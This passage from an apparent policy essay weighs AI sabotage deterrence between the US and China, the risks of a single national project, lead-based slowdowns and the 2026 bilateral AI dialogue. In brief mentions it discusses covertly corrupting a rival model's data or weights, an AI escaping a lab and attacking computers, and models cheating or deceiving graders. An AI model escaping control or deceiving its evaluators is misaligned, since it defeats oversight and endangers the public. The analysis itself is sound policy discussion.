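The model for the second step is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the victim might not notice the sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the ladder clear to each other, build data centres far from cities and let inspectors confirm which sites only run consumer services. They hope for a standoff that postpones superintelligence while the two sides work out how to verify an agreement. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such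 a standoff is stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and is able to sabotage them.

Deterrence of this kind would probably be temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better algorithms and chips would keep shrinking the data centre a project needs, until there was no obvious site to attack. They also worry that a government might not realise its rival is serious, or might fire at a data centre because it wrongly believes the forbidden training is happening there.

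### Is one national project an easier target?

A single project is an easier target than several, and destroying it would achieve much more. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an American national project as a desert compound that satellites could easily see and a rival could attack preemptively. Katzke and Futerman add that tight security tends to concentrate a project in one place, which leaves it exposed to a single strike.

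Having several labs protects a bloc from sabotage because if one is disabled, another can take its place. On Epoch AI's September scores, OpenAI was less than a month behind Anthropic, so an attack that disabled Anthropic's best project would have set the American frontier back by less than a month. If an attack stopped a merged project for six months, it would set the whole bloc back by roughly six months. Consolidation would therefore make sabotage more effective and bring the two blocs closer than they are in 2026 to the mutual vulnerability that Hendrycks and colleagues want.

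If the threat of sabotage makes both projects hold back, safety researchers on both sides gain time. If only the leader is attacked, it loses time it could have spent on safety. A project with a seven-month lead that lost six months would have one month left, and its staff would be under pressure to catch up instead of testing their work. A project that expected an attack might also rush to finish before it happened.

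Better security could make conflict more likely. One reason for a national project is that the state can defend it from hackers, but a rival that can no longer use hackers to stop the project has only missiles left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call that situation dangerously unstable. Putting the data centre underground wouldn't remove the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the rival could attack during construction. A government would also find it harder to treat an attack on its own project as a crime against a company, so it would be under more pressure to retaliate.

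Covert sabotage has another drawback that its supporters rarely discuss. Corrupting a model's data or weights might leave it capable but with strange behaviour that its developers didn't cause and don't know to look for. If that model was the only one in its bloc, every institution there would get the same behaviour. An attack that visibly stops a training run is therefore safer for everyone than one that secretly alters the result.

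### How large a lead is enough to slow down?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because if they slow down more, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible, to give the companies room to be careful.

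The race model supports the basic logic. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by hostility (*e*), up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6 when hostility is 0.5, but only 0.3 when hostility is 1. Trying to widen the lead by every available means can therefore reduce safety. If tighter export controls made the lead 50% larger but doubled hostility, the leader's safety level would fall by a quarter.

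Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough. When she visited Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down. She asked how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

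Part of her case is that Americans keep finding new, often poor reasons to feel threatened. One is that Chinese researchers are going home, but of 100 Chinese-origin researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Another is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and more power can't make up for missing chips. China's supposed advantage in data is also doubtful, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of the text on the web and both countries' labs train largely on the same material.

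Qian is right that a lead without a target can't justify a slowdown, but governments could fix this by setting a target in advance. They could decide, for example, that developers will spend three months on safety work whenever independent tests put the lead above six months. Amodei's concern would remain, because tests of public models could miss what a rival has in secret. Two classified projects would make the lead much more uncertain. Outsiders can now estimate the gap from public indexes, but officials would have to rely on spies, and officials who have to guess a rival's progress will usually prefer to overestimate it.

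### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November.

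The announcement covers talks and incident reports but sets no limit on either country's AI development. This is much less than Katzke and Futerman's treaty would need, since neither side can inspect anything. It also does little for deterrence, which requires each government to know what the other would treat as a reason to attack. An incident channel could still help if an AI escaped from one country's lab and began attacking computers in the other, because the victim might otherwise mistake the attack for an act of war.

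Both countries entered the dialogue with several competing labs, so it doesn't depend on either having a single project. Separate labs might help, since their researchers can meet at conferences and compare published results, which staff on a classified project usually can't.

Rendall and colleagues think shared safety research is the most promising subject for cooperation, because no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. They compare it to the United States telling the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. This made Soviet weapons safer without making them more powerful. Some AI safety research is riskier to share, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. Tests that catch a model cheating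 or deceiving its graders would be easier to share, and developers in both countries already need them.
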